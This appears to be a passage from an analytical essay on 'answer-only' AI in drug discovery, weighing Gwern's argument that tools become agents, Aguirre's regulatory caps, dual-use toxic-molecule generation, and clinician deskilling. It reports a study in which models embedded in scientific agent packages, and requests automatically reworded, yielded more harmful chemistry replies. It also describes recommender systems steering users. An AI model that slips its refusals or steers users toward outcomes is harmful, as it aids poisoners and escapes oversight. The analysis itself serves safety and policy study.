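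A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Doctors used to give some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such beats were associated with sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, and many doctors had thought that was enough. Merck's explanation of the rofecoxib results also sounded reasonable. Understanding how a drug works can help people decide which harms to test for, but they still need to do the tests.

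Kaiser and colleagues suggest that scientists could leave an AI's inner workings unexplained and ask it for theories that people can understand and test. For an answer-only AI, this would mean asking it to explain the disease as well as propose a molecule. The explanation might take far more work to produce than the molecule, and if people refused every cure that came without an explanation, some patients would die waiting.

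How well people should understand a cure before using it depends on the patient and the treatment. Someone with a fatal disease and no other options could reasonably take a pill that had passed its trials even if nobody knew how it worked, especially if she could stop taking it when something went wrong. It would be much harder to accept not knowing how a treatment worked if it were meant for millions of healthy people, or if it changed a patient's genes in a way no doctor could reverse.

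## What people would do with such a system

Even if an answer-only AI gave honest, complete answers and had no stake in the outcome, its owners could still connect it to a laboratory, ask it for a poison or stop reading its answers closely. The restraint premise is that people will only let the system answer questions, will use its answers well and will keep the judgement they need to catch bad ones.

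### The pressure to let the system act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the best-known case that people won't limit an AI to answering questions. Gwern argues that systems that act will earn more than systems that only inform, and that they will also become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

The first premise rests partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest steps limit the speed of a whole process. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. A competitor can avoid this limit by removing the supervisor.

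A supervisor can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players may consult a program during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, were increasingly deciding games.

Customers also tend to want the result more than the advice. A driver would rather be at her destination than have excellent directions to it. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to AIs that act, but expects the pressure for it to continue.

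A company can give in to this pressure even if its system does nothing but answer. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then adopted a method that rewards the system for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the method's lead author said it let YouTube "lead the users toward a different state" and called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, has become a "secret agent", because Google presumably tests different versions on drivers and keeps those that people use most. Ordinary commercial tuning could likewise train an answer-only AI to choose answers for their effects.

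In the earlier comparison of laboratories, requiring a scientist's approval added only about a month to a whole drug development project. But the approval took up a quarter of each round, so a company that looked only at its laboratory would think that dropping it saved a lot of time. A month could also matter if two companies were racing to patent the same molecule, because the patent generally goes to whoever files first.

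For the second premise, Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, since it can always choose not to act. The proof doesn't show that the agent does better, and it holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The more important claim is that an agent learns much faster when it chooses its own data.

Suppose the Chagas team has 1,000 doses of a drug in increasing order and wants the lowest one that kills the parasite. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time, so it needs ten tests. If somebody else picks the doses at random, the team has to test about 700 for a 50% chance of finding the right one.

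However, the system doesn't have to run those ten tests itself. As Karnofsky pointed out, a tool can request the data it needs from people, which takes longer but doesn't make the answer worse. Many of Gwern's other examples happen entirely inside a computer, such as choosing which training examples to study or how long to work on a question. So did the training of AlphaGo, the Go program, which started by imitating human games and then became better than any person by playing against itself. The second premise is therefore a good argument against an AI that only sees old data, but a weak one against an AI that requests new data from people.

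People might also hand over control because the system honestly advises them to. A critic of Scientist AI warned that a plan for curing cancer might include building an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect such plans: the AI itself is one of the most effective resources its users have.

Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligent oracle without goals of its own is possible in theory. But they say human feedback is slow and expensive, and they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which builds agents, but recent practice is consistent with their forecast. Tomašev and colleagues describe a shift in scientific AI from single systems that do narrow tasks to groups of agents that manage whole research projects. OpenAI has already connected a model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, and Isomorphic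 Labs has added agents to its simulation models. Even LawZero plans to build an agent on top of its Predictor.

People still do most of the physical work in medical research, but this is weak evidence that laboratories are holding back from automating it. Robots are bad at handling mice, so laboratories have had little chance to replace the people who do it. Their restraint will be easier to judge once robots improve.

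### Rules for building only tools

Some people want governments to impose the restraint that companies lack. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposes that countries build powerful tools but forbid, at least for now, systems that combine great autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. His plan would allow an answer-only AI to be general and very intelligent because it would lack autonomy. He argues that medicine already has plenty of talented researchers and that they should get better tools.

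Foresight Institute has published a similar scenario, in which tools with limited agency deliver many of the benefits people expect from more general AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) likewise rejects what it calls a "race to replace" people.

Aguirre's plan has four main rules. The numbers count the arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| Rule | When it applies | What it would mean for an answer-only AI |
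|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Above 10²⁵ operations in training, or 10¹⁸ a second in use | Developers of a large system would have to report it |
| Hard caps | At 10²⁷ operations in total, or 10²⁰ a second in use | The caps would limit it as much as an agent |
| Strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault | When a system is highly autonomous, general and capable | Developers could escape it by showing that the system is passive |
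| Licences | In tiers that rise with capability | It would need stronger proof of safety as it became more capable |

He thinks governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the necessary hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of those chips. The chips could also carry locks that reveal their location or stop them working without a renewed permit.

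The caps would become harder to maintain as software improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed to reach the same performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years. He accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the limit.

A cap on computing also limits a system's size, not whether it acts. Developers can turn an answering model into an agent by adding ordinary software around it, without retraining it. Aguirre himself warns that it may be hard to build a general, highly capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Keeping systems passive would therefore depend mostly on the liability rule, and lawsuits usually come after the harm, although he would also let judges halt dangerous projects in advance.

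The rules would need to cover many countries and companies at once. Fortune (2026) cites experts who say no AI company can credibly slow down alone because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. Genewein and colleagues call common international rules elusive and perhaps unrealistic, and warn that development could move to countries with weaker oversight. But they also cite surveys in which the public strongly supports regulation even when it would delay benefits, and they expect that a serious accident could make much stricter rules possible. Aguirre notes that no army has bred cloned soldiers, but concedes that outsiders have rarely stopped a great power from developing something it badly wants.

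Aguirre acknowledges that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but he argues that the world can wait until more autonomous AI is safe and that almost everyone would still benefit. People who die during the wait from a disease that could have been cured sooner would not benefit. How much his plan would harm them depends on how much faster an agent would find cures. For diseases that progress slowly, the difference may be small as long as trials take ten years.

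Restraint is also easier to enforce in medicine than in most fields. Governments already decide who may run a trial or prescribe a drug, and they require people to take responsibility for both. They have much less control over which software chemists use before a drug reaches patients, so the rules would probably be harder to enforce in the laboratory than in the clinic.

### Honest answers to harmful questions

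An honest, complete answer can still help someone do harm. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an exercise at a small American drug company. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked how people might misuse their technology, a possibility they wrote had never occurred to them before. Their AI model designed possible medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules, but for the exercise they reversed this to favor them. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and a predicted molecule is a long way from a usable weapon.

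The model gave its best estimates, just as it did when they asked for medicines. Predicting which molecules are poisonous is part of designing safe drugs, so developers can't remove the dangerous knowledge without making the system worse at medicine. More candid answers can even make misuse easier. If the Chagas team asks about a molecule, a complete answer might include a warning that a small change would make it deadly, and a poisoner could use that warning.

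Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether models still refuse when they are built into scientific agents. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models on their own, and then to the same models inside five software packages that connect a model to scientific tools.

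GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful reply to 2% of plain requests within three tries. Inside three of the packages, that rose to 20%, 24% and 72%. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, did no worse inside any package than on its own. But the results changed when a program kept rewording each request based on the model's earlier replies.

| Model | Harmful replies alone | Harmful replies inside the five packages |
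|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8% to 30% |

An AI graded the replies, and no chemist confirmed that the harmful ones would have worked. Lee and colleagues also don't know which part of the packages weakened the refusals. Still, the results suggest that a company that tests its safeguards on a model that only answers questions can't assume they will work after a customer turns it into an agent. Restricting the system to answering questions would therefore also make misuse somewhat easier to prevent.

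Safeguards also hinder honest researchers. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a filter against weapons-related requests raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, while using about 24% more computing. But we can't infer much from that average about a laboratory whose questions are mostly about poisons or dangerous germs. Suppose toxicologists ask a system a million questions, and ten come from people who mean harm. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop nine or ten dangerous requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones.

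Developers could reduce this problem by checking who is asking and giving approved laboratories fuller answers. A large company could pass this check easily, while a small hospital in rural Bolivia that treats Chagas patients might not. Approval also wouldn't stop a dishonest member of an approved laboratory from misusing the answers. Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive, which implies that answers alone can be dangerous.

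How dangerous the instructions are depends partly on the asker's skills. AI gave the laboratory novices in the earlier trial no clear benefit, but a trained chemist or virologist would have less trouble following the instructions.

### Who owns the answers

A system that knew many cures would give great power to whoever decided what to ask it. In a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that the operator might have no right to that power or might not use it for the common good. He adds that much could depend on which questions people ask, in what order, and who sees the answers.

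The owner's choice of questions could harm patients even if no one misused an answer. Chagas disease mostly affects poor people in Latin America, so a company that ranked its questions by expected profit might never ask about it. The market incentives that left halicin undeveloped would then determine which cures anyone looked for, as well as which ones patients received.

Honest forecasts are also valuable to people who aren't looking for cures. An investor who knew a company's drug would fail its trial could bet against the company's shares. An insurer could ask which applicants were likely to develop an expensive illness and refuse to cover them.

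Public or non-profit ownership could change which questions come first. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative worked with the drug company Sanofi to develop fexinidazole, a pill for sleeping sickness that European regulators endorsed in 2018. Few companies would have developed it for profit, because the patients are poor and live mostly in remote parts of Africa. Aguirre favours new kinds of public and non-profit AI development, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that markets for AI-driven science may need to be deliberately designed so that someone funds research in the public interest. But an advanced AI costs far more than a single drug. LawZero, for example, had raised only a small fraction of what a full-scale Scientist AI would cost.

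Preventing misuse can conflict with sharing power. If one organisation controls the system, it can screen users and refuse dangerous requests, but everyone else depends on its goodwill. If the developers publish the model, a laboratory in Bolivia can ask about Chagas disease without permission, but someone else can ask how to make a poison, and Aguirre assumes that people will remove any safeguard they can. As a compromise, a public body could run the system, publish the questions people ask, and release medical answers after screening them for danger. Someone would still have to do the screening, and the public body would hold much of the power that a private owner would otherwise have.

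### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a system for years may become worse at the work it does for them. Gwern compares overseers to drivers who follow GPS directions, and expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. The best-known measurement of such a loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the study covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

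| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The 19 doctors were all experienced. If the difference of six percentage points came from a loss of skill, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they were missing adenomas they would previously have found. The plausible range for the difference was 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

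However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or patient characteristics the researchers didn't measure. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution for such reasons. The review's search found no other direct evidence of lost skill. Researchers in Norway have also run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, to see whether doctors improve or get worse as they use the software.

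The software does help while it is running. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. The gain was clear among experts but not among less experienced doctors. Many of the extra growths that AI finds are very small, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody yet knows whether removing them prevents deaths.

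Taken at face value, the two results imply that AI raises adenoma detection by 12.5 points when it is on, and that past reliance on it lowers detection by six points when it is off. Doctors would then find more adenomas overall as long as they had the software for at least a third of their procedures. The two studies covered different countries and patients, so the exact fraction means little, but a hospital that always had working software would probably find more adenomas.

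An answer-only AI changes this calculation because its users are also supposed to catch its errors. The hospital needs the doctor's own skill mainly when the software is off, but the Chagas team needs a toxicologist's own skill whenever the system gives a wrong answer, and the team can't predict when that will happen.

Suppose scientists catch 80% of a system's dangerous answers by reading them, and tests and trials catch 95% of the rest. Together they miss one in a hundred. If reliance on the system reduced the scientists' catch rate by about a fifth, as in the Polish study, they would catch about 63%, and nearly two in a hundred dangerous answers would get through, almost double the original number. Judging a molecule is very different from spotting a growth on a screen, so the real loss of skill could be smaller or larger.

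The effect might also take a generation to appear. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before they had software to help, but a toxicologist who trained with an answer-only AI might never have judged a molecule alone. She could still run the standard tests but would find it harder to think of unusual ones, which are the most likely to catch a harm that the system left out of its answers.

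In 2013, the US aviation regulator tried to prevent this kind of loss by encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. The Chagas scientists could write down their own assessment of a molecule before seeing the system's answer, and practise on old drugs whose harms are now well known. Practising on old drugs would take time but wouldn't deprive any patient of the system's help, whereas a hospital that switched off its software for a tenth of its colonoscopies to keep its doctors in practice would probably miss more adenomas.

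A company under pressure to save money would be tempted to skip this practice, especially after years of good answers. If it then learned that the system had been leaving out certain risks, it would need toxicologists who could review those years of decisions without the system's help, but by then most toxicologists might have learned their work from the system.
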